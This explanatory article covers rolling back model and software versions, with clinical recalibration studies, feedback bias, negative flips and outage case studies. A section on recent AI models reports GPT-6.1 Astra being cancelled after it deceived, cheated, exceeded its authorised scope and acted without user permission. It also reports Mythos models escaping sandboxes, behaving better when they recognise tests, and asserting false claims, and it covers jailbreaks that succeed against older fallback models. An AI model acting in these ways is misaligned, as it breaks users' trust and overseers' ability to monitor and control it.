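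Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel tested this on lung transplants in the United States in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (2021). They built a starting model to predict death within a year, using 2,853 patients from 2007 to 2009, of whom 17.8% died. They then went quarter by quarter through the 10,948 transplants from 2010 to 2015, when 13.2% of patients died. After each quarter, they updated the model by one of several methods and tested it on the next quarter's patients. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), so lower is better.

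| Method | Brier score | AUROC | Calibration slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never update | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| Adjust the intercept every quarter | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.76 |
| Refit every quarter on that quarter's patients | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.02 |
| Refit every quarter on the last two years' patients | 0.113 | 0.602 | 0.76 |

Refitting on a single quarter was the worst method. Each quarter had about 60 deaths from which to estimate 15 numbers, so much of what the model fitted was noise. A slope of 0.02 means that the differences between its predictions carried almost no information. Going back from the newest of these models to the 2007–2009 model would have improved the ranking without worsening the Brier score. Adjusting only the intercept, which keeps the old model's weights, did as well as refitting on eight times as much data.

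Quarterly refitting was not significantly different from never updating, so the full results don't support the conclusion in the paper's abstract that all methods of updating led to meaningful improvement. The test also favoured every kind of updating, because each update used one quarter's outcomes to predict for patients who received transplants in the next quarter. Those outcomes take a year to observe, so a real programme would have had to wait for them before updating.

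Recalibration also did well when conditions changed much faster. In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022) studied 34,912 COVID-19 patients in twelve New York hospitals from March 2020 to May 2022. The share of patients who survived for 28 days rose from 77.0% in the early cohorts to 89.1% in the later one. For the 25,677 patients in the later cohort, the frozen model's probabilities were off by an average of 11.9 percentage points.

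Levy and colleagues then had a program check the last 2,000 patients every 500 patients and update the model whenever the average gap exceeded 3 points. Adjusting only the intercept reduced the overall gap to 2.1 points, adjusting the intercept and slope reduced it to 1.6, and re-estimating all the weights reduced it to 1.4. The AUROC was 0.758 for the frozen model and between 0.749 and 0.755 for the three updated versions. Recalibration doesn't change the ranking of patients scored at the same time, but the pooled AUROC moves a little because patients from different months got different corrections. For a model built from decision trees, re-estimating the weights with additional inputs lowered the AUROC from 0.762 to 0.736.

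Most of the error in a model from the first wave thus came from one number, even though treatments, vaccines and variants of the virus had all changed. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* (Reynard, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reviews earlier work with a similar result. For heart surgery and prostate cancer, several ways of updating improved the models by about the same amount, although random forests did much worse than the other methods in the prostate study.

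Frequent retraining can still help. In Williams, Sinha and colleagues' study of emergency admissions, it cut the error in forecast beds by roughly 40%. An emergency department sees far more patients in a quarter than a transplant programme does, which presumably explains much of the difference. Jenkins and colleagues also cite a statistical procedure for choosing between updates, which sometimes selected a full revision even in small samples. But when Schnellinger and colleagues tried a procedure of this type with quarterly data, it gave an AUROC of 0.575 and a slope of 0.12. An operator who retrains often on little data has good reason to keep older versions.

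### When the warning prevents the outcome

The prevented outcomes that bias a replay can also bias these comparisons, and they distort the predictions of the next model trained on them. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with flu vaccination. When a model predicts a high risk of flu, people get vaccinated and few fall ill. A new model trained on that season's data then predicts a low risk, which suggests that nobody needs the vaccine.

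The first model estimates the risk given the inputs. Its successor estimates the risk given the inputs and the fact that someone is already acting on the first model. Replacing the first model removes the protection those actions provided, so the successor's estimates are no longer accurate.

Suppose a certain kind of patient has a 40% risk of needing intensive care without extra attention from nurses, and that this attention prevents a share of cases equal to twice the model's risk score. The hospital's first model correctly scores these patients at 40%. The nurses then prevent 80% of the cases, so a second model trained on the results gives a score of 8%. At that score the patients get little attention, their risk rises to 34%, and the third model gives that score. The fourth gives 13%. Later scores keep alternating above and below 22%, getting closer each time. At 22%, the score equals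 the risk that remains after the nurses respond to it.

If the nurses' attention instead prevents a share of cases equal to two and a half times the score, the first model's score of 40% leads them to prevent every case. The next model gives zero, the one after it gives 40% again, and the scores alternate forever. Liley and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If h(z) is the risk that results when the model gives a score of z, then h slopes downward, because a higher score brings more help, and exactly one score z₀ satisfies h(z₀) = z₀. If the slope at z₀ is −1 or steeper, the scores end up alternating between two values unless they started exactly at z₀. The proof already assumes that each model learns its data perfectly and uses only the latest period, so more data or better algorithms would not help.

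In the alternating case, the older version can be the right one for patients whom nobody is protecting. But in a replay, version 6 will seem to overestimate risk, because nurses acting on version 7's list have prevented some of the outcomes that version 6 predicts. An engineer who recalibrates version 6 against the recorded outcomes will lower its scores for exactly the patients the list has been protecting. If the nurses then watch those patients less closely, the prevented outcomes will return.

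A model can also appear less accurate because its warnings lead to successful treatment. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) shows this with a simulation in which a model's true accuracy stayed the same while more clinicians acted on its warnings. When the chance of treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the model's measured sensitivity was about 40% too low, and the measured share of its warnings that were right was about 65% too low. Someone monitoring the model could respond to such figures by updating or abandoning it, even though it works.

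Their correction adds back the outcomes that the model prevented. In the earlier replay example, early treatment kept 10 patients on the ward, and the correction would count their flags as correct. To use it, the hospital must know how well the treatment works and have recorded everything that influences who gets it. Ansari and colleagues tested the method only on simulated data, for yes-or-no warnings with a single prediction per patient.

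Liley and colleagues describe a simpler remedy, a hold-out group of patients whose scores nobody sees. These patients' outcomes directly show what the risk is when nobody acts on the score. Ansari and colleagues object that this denies some patients a tool that has become part of normal care. The objection is strongest when the model is known to help, which is also when the bias is largest.

Without a hold-out group, the engineer can look at patients whom both versions score far below the threshold. The list gave nurses no reason to treat these patients differently, so if version 6 also predicts twice as many outcomes as occur in this group, prevention is unlikely to explain the overprediction. The check is rough because excluding patients whom version 7 scores highly also excludes some whose risk version 6 underestimated.

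### Checks before restoring a version

The engineer can check version 6's probabilities by replaying it on recent patients. The quickest check is the observed-to-expected ratio, which is the number of outcomes divided by the sum of the predicted probabilities. A ratio of 0.5 means version 6 predicts twice as many outcomes as occur.

The ratio can be 1 while the model overestimates high risks and underestimates low ones, so the engineer also fits the equation that Reynard and colleagues use for recalibration:

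new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Here b is the calibration slope. Under pure label shift, b is 1 and a is the logarithm of the multiplier, which is −0.98 in the example with 10% and 4%. A slope below 1 means the scores are too extreme. If b were 0.7 and a were 0, a score of 90% would correspond to an actual probability of 82%, and a score of 5% to 11%. A slope far above 1 means the scores are too close together. In *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework*, intensive-care models had slopes between 2.8 and 3.5 on four databases, although they ranked patients well.

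Neither number can show that a model is wrong only in the middle of the scale. For example, its predictions might be accurate at 5% and 60% but wrong at 20%, where the hospital makes its decision. A curve of observed against predicted risk can show this if there are enough patients. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) advise against the older Hosmer–Lemeshow test because it often misses problems and doesn't show what is wrong or by how much.

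How far to trust the ratio depends mainly on the number of outcomes. If the hospital sees 200 new patients a day and 4% of them go to intensive care, the approximate 95% intervals around a ratio of 0.50 are:

| Days of patients | Patients | Outcomes | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 200 | 8 | 0.25 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 80 | 0.40 to 0.62 |
| 25 | 5,000 | 200 | 0.44 to 0.57 |

Van Calster and colleagues' 2023 paper gives a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome, and the 2019 paper suggests at least 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without for a precise curve. If 4% of patients have the outcome, finding 200 cases takes about 5,000 patients. The engineer doesn't have to wait 25 days for them, because version 6 can score last month's records this afternoon. But only patients seen after the population changed count. If it changed a week ago, there are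 56 outcomes, which is enough for the ratio but too few for the curve.

The same checks should cover the main subgroups. *Cardiac surgery in older patients* compares EuroSCORE predictions with deaths between 2002 and 2016. In the final year, patients in their seventies had an average predicted risk of 10.6% and a death rate of 3.0%, and for those aged 80 and over, the figures were 15.0% and 4.4%. In both groups the observed odds were about 0.26 times the predicted odds, so the same correction would have worked for both. Other subgroups may not agree as closely, since Hickey and colleagues found differences between urgent operations and weak hearts. Small subgroups also take longer to check. If people over 85 make up a quarter of the patients and 8% of them have the outcome, ten days give 40 outcomes, and the ratio is known only to within about a third.

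### Restoring with and without recalibration

Suppose version 6 passes on slope and ranking but has a ratio of 0.5, and 40 of the next 1,000 patients have scores near 30%. Their true risk is 13.8%, so five or six of them will go to intensive care and about 34 will not. Restoring version 6 without recalibrating it puts all 40 on the list. Recalibrating it as well takes them off, which spares the nurses about 34 false alarms but misses the five or six patients who will go to intensive care.

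Whether that is a gain depends on how the hospital weighs missed patients against false alarms. A 20% threshold implies that a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, because at that risk four patients don't have the outcome for every one who does. With that weighting, the 34 false alarms outweigh the misses, which are equivalent to 22 false alarms, so recalibration is better. A hospital that considers a miss ten times as bad would prefer to keep the 40 patients on the list. It should then lower its threshold to 9% and also recalibrate, since relying on scores that happen to be too high would stop working as soon as the outcome rate changed again.

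Recalibration requires little data and no access to the model's weights. The study of intensive-care models recommends fitting the recalibration on 6 to 12 months of the hospital's own admissions and repeating the checks every quarter. After a sudden change, most of those admissions would predate the change, so a few weeks of recent patients would be better. Adjusting the intercept helped even for lung transplant programmes, which had only about 60 deaths a quarter. *Development and Temporal Validation of a Discharge-Based Administrative Data Risk Model*, on readmissions after surgery for endometrial cancer, likewise reports that recalibration improved the probabilities for patients from later years and left the AUROC unchanged.

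Restoring the older model without correcting it is sometimes the better choice. A correction based on eight outcomes could easily be wrong by a factor of two, which is worse than leaving a model 20% off. And if the ratio is low because the nurses are preventing outcomes, the correction would remove the warnings that help them do so.

### Conditions that come back

Suppose version 6 was trained on last winter's patients, 9% of whom went to intensive care, and version 7 on this summer's, 4.5% of whom did. When the flu returns in December, the odds of a patient needing intensive care roughly double. Version 7 estimates a 10.6% risk for a patient whose true risk is 20%, so the patient is left off the list. Version 6 correctly estimates 20%. The older version already fits December's patients, and recalibrating it on November's data would make it less accurate.

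The engineer can confirm this with the observed-to-expected ratio in the first weeks of December. Last winter's record isn't enough, because slow trends continue alongside seasonal changes. If treatment has improved since then, as it did throughout the EuroSCORE's decade, version 6's predictions will be somewhat too high even in a typical winter.

Multiplying version 7's odds by 2.1 every December would correct it just as well if only the outcome rate changes with the season. Jenkins and colleagues describe a related approach that uses the calendar date as a model input. The older version has a lasting advantage only when the relation between the predictors and the outcome also changes with the season, for example if a fever with low oxygen saturation is a sign of much greater risk in January than in July. Version 6 learned that difference from last winter's patients, and adjusting version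 7's overall level cannot reproduce it.

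## Checking which fixes and abilities the older version lacks

An older version that suits December's patients still lacks every repair the engineers have made since they built it. Suppose version 7 introduced the fault that the hospital now wants to remove, but also stopped flagging dialysis patients just because their creatinine is always high, and added support for scanned ward notes. Restoring version 6 would undo all three changes, so the engineer needs to know what else changed besides the fault and which patients now depend on those changes.

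### Negative flips

A negative flip is a case that one version gets right and its replacement gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the term for upgrades and defines the negative flip rate as the share of all cases that are negative flips. In a rollback, the older version is the replacement, so the negative flips are the cases counted as breaks in the replay. A positive flip is a case that goes from wrong to right, so every positive flip in an upgrade becomes a negative flip when the operator rolls back.

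Suppose both versions get 900 of the same 1,000 patients right:

| | Version 6 right | Version 6 wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 7 right | 840 | 60 |
| Version 7 wrong | 60 | 40 |

A rollback leaves the hospital's accuracy at 90%, but the older version gets 60 of the 1,000 patients wrong whom the current version gets right, a negative flip rate of 6%. This rate can't be calculated from the two accuracy figures, which would be the same with no negative flips (if both versions fail on the same 100 patients) or with 100 (if they share no errors). McNemar's test doesn't detect the problem either, because it compares the 60 patients only the current version gets right with the 60 only the older version gets right, and correctly finds no difference in accuracy.

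Most of the flips may also be in one group. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 patients are on dialysis, and version 7 gets 45 of them right while version 6 gets only 5. Then 40 of the 60 negative flips are in dialysis patients. Rolling back lowers accuracy for them from 90% to 10% and raises it for everyone else from 90% to about 94%.

*Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021) describes two related measures. One is the share of right predictions that stay right, here 840 of 900, or 93%. The other is the share of the replacement's errors that are not new, here 40 of 100. The paper also cites earlier work that found many negative flips between models that differed only in the random numbers at the start of training. So some flips will appear even if nobody repaired anything between the versions.

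Flips are common in language models too. *MUSCLE* (2024) compares successive models on multiple-choice tasks. On one task, Meta's Llama 1 had an accuracy of 72.74% and Llama 2 had 72.91%, yet the upgrade turned 10.27% of all answers from right to wrong. Going back would turn about 10.44% from right to wrong, with almost no change in accuracy. On another task, Microsoft's Phi 1.5 scored 69.76% and Phi 2 scored 78.02%, and the upgrade had only 3.09% negative flips. A rollback from Phi 2 would have about 11.35%. In general, *MUSCLE* found more negative flips in upgrades that brought smaller gains, so individual answers need the closest checking when two versions have nearly equal scores.

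A random sample may include too few cases of a rare problem. If a repair concerns one patient in 500, a sample of 1,000 will include about two such patients. So the engineer should go through the list of changes since version 6 and run version 6 on test cases made for each repair. Version 6 passed all its tests when the hospital released it, but the tests for later repairs didn't exist yet.

### Counting changed decisions

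Finding negative flips requires knowing the right answer. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a statistic that doesn't. For each request x, let g(x) be the kind of outcome a version chooses, such as answering, declining to answer, handing the request to a person or authorising an action. The disagreement between the old and new versions is

D = P[g(x, old) ≠ g(x, new)]

which the operator estimates by running both on the same set of requests. For the hospital, the outcome is whether a patient goes on the list. D is then all the flips together, here (60 + 60)/1,000 = 12%, while the difference in accuracy is zero. In the earlier replay with 90 fixes and 50 breaks among 2,000 patients, D was 7% and the difference 2 points.

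D can be high because a version improved, so Abbas and colleagues use it only to find requests that someone should inspect. This saves a lot of work because a doctor can read 120 records more easily than 1,000. A language model may also make different choices on the same request, so it makes sense to first run one version twice and measure how much disagreement comes from chance.

The statistic D doesn't measure changes in what an answer contains. If both versions answer a question about a drug dose and the older one gives ten times the right amount, D stays the same because both outcomes are of the same kind. Abbas and colleagues therefore check correctness separately. D also weights every disagreement equally. Suppose a rollback changes the outcome for 40 of 1,000 customer requests. In 38 of them the older version passes the request to staff unnecessarily, and in 2 it authorises a refund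 that the newer version would have referred to a person. D is 4%, but the 2 refunds probably matter more than the 38 unnecessary referrals.

For failures too serious to price, the paper sets limits that no average gain can offset. An older version that exceeds one of them is out of the running, however well it does on ordinary requests. Abbas and colleagues recommend testing every update both on a permanent set of requests and on a fresh set from changed conditions. A rollback deserves the same treatment, with the permanent set as it stands today. (The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, so it gives no idea of how large D usually is.)

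### Two recent pairs of models

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled it in September. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that people had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the new model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported what it had done. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, cites the Wall Street Journal's report that it sometimes continued a task without asking the user for permission. The model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described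 a trade-off between reducing laziness and staying within scope, which suggests that the improvement and the regressions may have had the same cause.

Anthropic's Mythos models show the opposite pattern. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). In the company's controlled tests, the model was less prone to escape from sandboxes, environments meant to isolate a program from other systems (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). An operator who went back to an earlier Mythos model because of an unrelated fault could lose that improvement.

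Test results need to be read with caution because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Anthropic's readings of internal activity linked such recognition to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that the company hardly estimates how this changes the model's behaviour. Suppose the shares were the same in the sandbox tests and recognition prevented every escape. If the two models otherwise escaped equally often, their measured escape rates would be in the ratio 57 to 65, so recognition alone would make Mythos 5.2's rate about 12% lower. If recognition was much more common in the sandbox, though, the tests would be weaker evidence about ordinary use.

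Going back to Mythos 5.1 would bring other problems. Anthropic found it less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often followed system prompts that told it to assert false claims. It would also be less useful for security work. Pogorelec quotes an engineer at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, as saying that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1 in searches for vulnerabilities.

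A single upgrade can also make a model safer in one way and riskier in another. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the newer model is more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety restrictions, but its written reasoning is less reliable for monitoring it. An operator has to decide which behaviours matter for the work and test both versions on those, because neither age nor a single safety score can rank them.

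### Security holes that reopen

Some software blocks a return to an earlier version. An Android phone, for example, can store a minimum version number in protected memory and block anything older from starting. Otherwise a thief could install an older version and exploit a security flaw that the makers have since fixed. The phone normally raises the stored number only after the new version has started successfully, so the owner can still go back if the update doesn't work.

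A language model usually has no such protection, although its versions differ in security too. Its best-known weakness is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what its training was meant to prevent. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer tasks. It also retests GPT-6 Astra on jailbreaks found in earlier rounds. Going back to GPT-5.6 Sol would lose that gain in robustness. Jailbreaks are text, so anyone who kept one that used to work could try it again.

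The operator should run the older version on every attack collected since its release. Replaying ordinary traffic won't reveal which defenses are missing, because attackers choose requests that exploit those gaps. If 1 request in 100,000 is an attack, a replay of 10,000 will probably contain none.

The newer version may not be more resistant to every attack. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) uses the term "robustness negative flip" for an input that becomes vulnerable to attack after an update, even if the model still handles the unaltered input correctly. Both versions therefore need to be tested against the same attacks.

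Older models can be a weak point even without a rollback. Anthropic's Fable models have filters that pass certain blocked requests to an older model. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on this fallback model. The source is a pseudonymous blog, however, and the result doesn't prove that the newer model would have resisted the same attacks, because the filter presumably sent the most dangerous requests to the fallback.

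An operator can copy the phone's rule by keeping a list of versions that nobody may restore. If an older version fails only on a few known attacks, a filter in front of it may be enough, provided someone tests the two together.

### Undoing one change or all of them

The operator may be able to undo the change that caused the fault and keep the rest. Anthropic did this when it removed one line from Claude Code's system prompt. Filters are often separate from the model as well. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, as Pogorelec explains, and differ in their safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists an update to Fable 5's biology safeguards that substantially reduced false positives. Some operators use adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained for one task on top of a fixed base model. They can remove or replace these without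 changing the base.

| What the operator reverts | What stays | What to test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | Nothing added since the old version | Every later repair, known attacks, accuracy on today's cases |
| A line of the prompt | Weights, filters, adapters | The fault, then a broad range of requests, since a prompt can affect any answer |
| A filter | Weights, prompt, adapters | Harmful requests it should block, harmless ones it should pass, and what happens to blocked requests |
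| An adapter | Base weights, prompt, filters | The adapter's task, refusals, and whether the restored adapter matches the base model |

In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. When it blocks a request, an older model answers instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. If the filter accounts for the whole difference, restoring the earlier filter would send about 2.2 times as many requests to older models. Anthropic considers the newer safeguards equally robust, so this might not improve safety.

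Undoing one change keeps the other repairs, but it usually creates a combination that has never been in service. Five separate changes allow 32 combinations, and users may have seen only two of them, the one with every change and the one with none. A full rollback restores parts that once worked together, as long as the operator restores all of them.

To find the change at fault, the engineer should start from the faulty version and undo changes in it. Adding each change separately to the old version may miss the cause, because some faults appear only when two changes are combined. The changes behind the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had each looked beneficial alone. If there are many changes and only one is at fault, the engineer can undo half of them, see whether the fault disappears, and repeat the search within the half that contains the faulty change, which takes four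 rounds for sixteen changes.

Changes inside one set of weights are much harder to separate. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, suggest a compromise, which in its simplest form is

mixed weights = a × old weights + (1 − a) × new weights

with a between 0 and 1. In their experiments on classification, this reduced negative flips and kept the new model's gain in accuracy. It requires access to both sets of weights, so customers of a hosted model can't use it. *MUSCLE* trains an adapter for the same purpose. On the Llama task this cut negative flips from 10.27% to 6.10%, but on the Phi task they rose slightly, from 3.09% to 3.33%. Neither result shows that mixing would remove a harmful behaviour, so the operator would have to test the mixture like any new model.

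If the harm is serious and nobody knows the cause, there may be no time for such a search. The operator can then restore the whole older version, if it passes the tests for severe failures and known attacks, and add the later repairs back one at a time. The hospital might start with the dialysis repair, replaying recent patients' cases to check that the original fault doesn't return with it.

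## Stored data and migrations: what software rollback failures show

A restored version that passes every test on recent patients still has to work with records it did not write. While version 7 was in service, the hospital's programs stored new records, filled caches and sent each other messages. Restoring version 6 leaves all of that data unchanged. Ordinary software has the same problem, and published accounts of several outages show how it can make a rollback fail or slow a recovery.

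Rolling back a program is easy if it stores no data. The operator can keep the old version ready on a second set of servers and switch users back to it within seconds. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, lists "zero data loss" among the advantages of this arrangement, but only for systems that store no data.

### Renaming a column

Suppose the hospital's database has a column called "creat" for creatinine. Version 7 comes with a migration, a script that changes how the database stores its records. The migration renames the column to "creatinine". The hospital releases version 7 on Monday morning, and on Thursday evening the engineer decides to roll it back.

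1. On Monday the migration renames the column. The existing values don't change.
2. From Monday to Thursday, version 7 reads and writes "creatinine". About 800 new patients arrive, and the database has never held their values under any other name.
3. On Thursday the engineer restores version 6. It asks for "creat", the database returns an error, and the nurses get no list.

This failure is easy to notice, and it is easy to repair because renaming the column back loses no data. Restoring Sunday night's backup would also bring back the old name, but it would delete everything the hospital has recorded since, including the records of those 800 patients.

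A migration that avoids this error can do more harm. Version 7 might add a new column, copy the old values into it and leave "creat" in place. Version 6 then starts normally after the rollback, but "creat" is empty for patients admitted since Monday, so the preprocessing fills in a typical value of 1.0 milligrams per decilitre. The model then treats a patient whose true value is 4.0, a sign of serious kidney trouble, as healthy, and the patient may drop off the list without any error message.

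Changing what a field means while keeping its name is just as bad. If version 7 stores creatinine in micromoles per litre under the old name, rolling back causes the same corruption as the laboratory's change of units in the earlier example.

The trouble also continues after the rollback. In the two-column case, version 6 writes the next week's values to "creat". When the engineer repairs and re-releases version 7, it reads from "creatinine" and misses that week's values. Someone has to merge the columns, and whoever does so needs the measurement times to know which value is current when a patient has one in each.

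### Backward and forward compatibility

Code is backward compatible if it can read data the previous version wrote, and forward compatible if it can read data the next version will write. A release needs the new code to be backward compatible, while a rollback needs the old code to be forward compatible.

| | Records in the old form | Records in the new form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old code | works | works only if the old code is forward compatible |
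| New code | works only if the new code is backward compatible | works |

Teams soon discover a lack of backward compatibility, because the new version fails on existing records on its first day. A lack of forward compatibility, meaning that the old version can't read records written by the new one, can go unnoticed until someone tries to roll back. It's also harder to fix at that point, because programmers finished the old code before anyone had designed the new data format. In practice, teams have to protect the rollback by limiting what the new version writes.

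AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* calls a version "backwards compatible" if the operator can roll it back without errors. In the terms used here, that also requires the old code to be forward compatible with the new version.

According to AWS, the most common reason Amazon's engineers could not roll back was a change in protocol, the form in which programs store or exchange data. For example, if a new version compresses files before saving them, the old version can't read those files because it doesn't decompress them first.

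Changing a single number can make two versions incompatible. Suppose two servers send each other a signal every five seconds, and each closes the connection if it receives nothing for longer than that. If a new version changes the interval to ten seconds, a server still running the old version will disconnect from an upgraded server that is working properly. This happens even without a rollback, because large services upgrade a few servers at a time and the two versions run side by side for a while.

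Old code can also damage records that it reads without trouble. Suppose version 7 added a field to each patient's record to show whether they are on dialysis. After a rollback, version 6 reads the record, updates the pulse and saves only the fields it recognises. This deletes the dialysis entry, which is still missing when version 7 returns. AWS recommends that programs keep fields they don't recognise when they save a record. Scripts can cause the same loss, and Modern Work Mindset's *Azure Front Door as Single Point of Failure* (2025) advises setting each script to use a specific version of an interface, because an incompatible change can silently drop fields.

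### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker whose trading made up about a tenth of the volume in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US stock-market regulator, describes how the firm lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of faulty trading.

Knight had a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The program contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg used a counter of shares already traded to detect when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. If anyone had activated Power Peg after that, it would have kept sending orders after the customer's order was complete.

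In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to let its customers take part in a trading programme starting at the New York Stock Exchange on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no value attached to an order. On a server with the new code, "yes" meant the new programme, but on a server with the old code it still meant Power Peg.

Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no second technician checked the work. From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

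When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending orders to the exchanges regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so its engineers looked for the cause while the system went on trading.

In one attempt to stop the fault, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This left those servers with Power Peg too, and incoming orders still carried the flag set to "yes", so the rollback spread the fault from one server to all eight.

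Comparing the eight servers would have shown that the fault was on the only one without the new code. Still, the engineers had a sensible reason to suspect the release, because it was a few days old and the trouble began on the first morning anyone used it.

The system made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders, or about 19,000 trades per order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and it had sold short another $3.15 billion of shares, which it did not own. The eventual loss comes to about $10 million per minute of trading. The SEC order doesn't give the time when Knight removed the new code, so it's unclear how much of this the rollback caused. Even a perfect rollback would not have undone the trades Knight had already made.

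I think the reused flag mattered more to the rollback than the missed server or the untested change of 2005. If the new programme had used its own flag, the old code would presumably have ignored it, and removing the new code would have done little harm. The SEC found that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event. A blog post, *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, ranks the untested change as the biggest failure and the missed server as perhaps the least serious.

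Switching the program off would have been safer than changing its version. The SEC faulted Knight for giving its staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013).

### GitHub, October 2018: writes in two places

GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, could not go back because two copies of its data had diverged. According to GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018), maintenance work disconnected its main data centre on the US East Coast from its network hub for 43 seconds. During the break, a program that manages GitHub's databases redirected writes to servers on the West Coast.

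The East Coast servers had accepted a few seconds of writes that had not reached the West Coast. The West Coast servers then began accepting new writes, so each side held data that the other lacked. Engineers call a closely related fault "split-brain", which GitHub (2018) had defined four months earlier as two servers both accepting writes as the main server, with neither detecting the other.

Merging such copies is hard because both can hold valid records that conflict. Suppose a shop's two databases each give order number 1001 to a different customer. Both orders are real, so a program can't combine the databases without a rule for which customer keeps the number.

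GitHub's West Coast databases had been accepting writes for nearly 40 minutes when its engineers were weighing their options. Going back to the East Coast servers would have discarded those writes. Staying with the West Coast made the site unusable for many people, because programs in the East had to send most database requests across the country. GitHub decided to accept a longer outage to protect the data. It would rebuild the East Coast databases from backups, bring them up to date from the West Coast and only then switch back.

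The repair took far longer than the fault that led to it. Some databases held several terabytes, and GitHub kept the backups with a remote storage service. Engineers tested the restore procedure every day, but they had never needed to rebuild a whole group of database servers this way. In the morning, they estimated that recovery would take another two hours, assuming that the copies would catch up at a steady rate. But new writes increased as users in Europe and then America started work. The East Coast servers took over writing again about 12 hours after the fault, and all the copies were up to date after about 17.5 hours.

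Even then, GitHub had a backlog of more than five million automatic notifications to other programs and 80,000 website builds. At first it lost about 200,000 of the notifications, because they had passed their built-in time limit while waiting. The service was degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes in all.

GitHub reports that it lost no user data, though it had to reconcile by hand the East Coast writes that had not been copied to the West Coast. One of its busiest database groups had 954 of them. Accepting a day of poor service to protect programmers' work seems reasonable, but a music service that stood to lose 40 minutes of play counts might have been right to switch back at once.

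### Azure Front Door, October 2025: a faulty "last known good" copy

Azure Front Door is a Microsoft network that carries internet traffic to customers' websites and to many of Microsoft's own services. Its servers hold settings for hundreds of thousands of customers. When a customer changes a setting, the system releases the change in stages and checks after each stage that the servers are healthy. If they are, it saves the result as the "last known good" configuration, which automatic rollback uses.

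On 29 October 2025, a sequence of changes involving two versions of Microsoft's control software produced settings that the servers could not handle. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) explains that the health checks passed because the servers crashed only later, while clearing old settings from memory. By then the faulty settings had spread worldwide and the system had saved them as "last known good", so rolling back to that copy would have restored the fault.

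InfoQ's *Azure Front Door Outage* (2025) gives the times of the response. Microsoft blocked further changes at 17:30 UTC and began sending out a "last known good" configuration at 17:40. It presumably used an older or corrected copy, and it has since made it easier to return to any earlier one. Customers were still affected until 00:05, more than six hours later. (InfoQ also quotes Microsoft's early explanation that a defect let the change bypass the safety checks. Tiwari and colleagues' later account is that the checks ran and passed.)

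Good settings alone did not restore the service, because the crashed servers had to load everything again. They normally do this in about an hour from a local cache of settings already translated into a usable form. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that a defect in the recovery process discarded the cache, so the servers had to translate every customer's settings from scratch, which took about four and a half hours.

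A copy should be called "known good" only if it has run for longer than a fault takes to appear. Microsoft has since changed how the servers process settings so that a fault of this kind appears within ten seconds, and it waits longer between stages. A worldwide change took 5 to 10 minutes before the outage and about 45 minutes after it, and by March 2026 Microsoft had reduced this to 20. Some of its critical services now have a separate set of servers that run on day-old settings.

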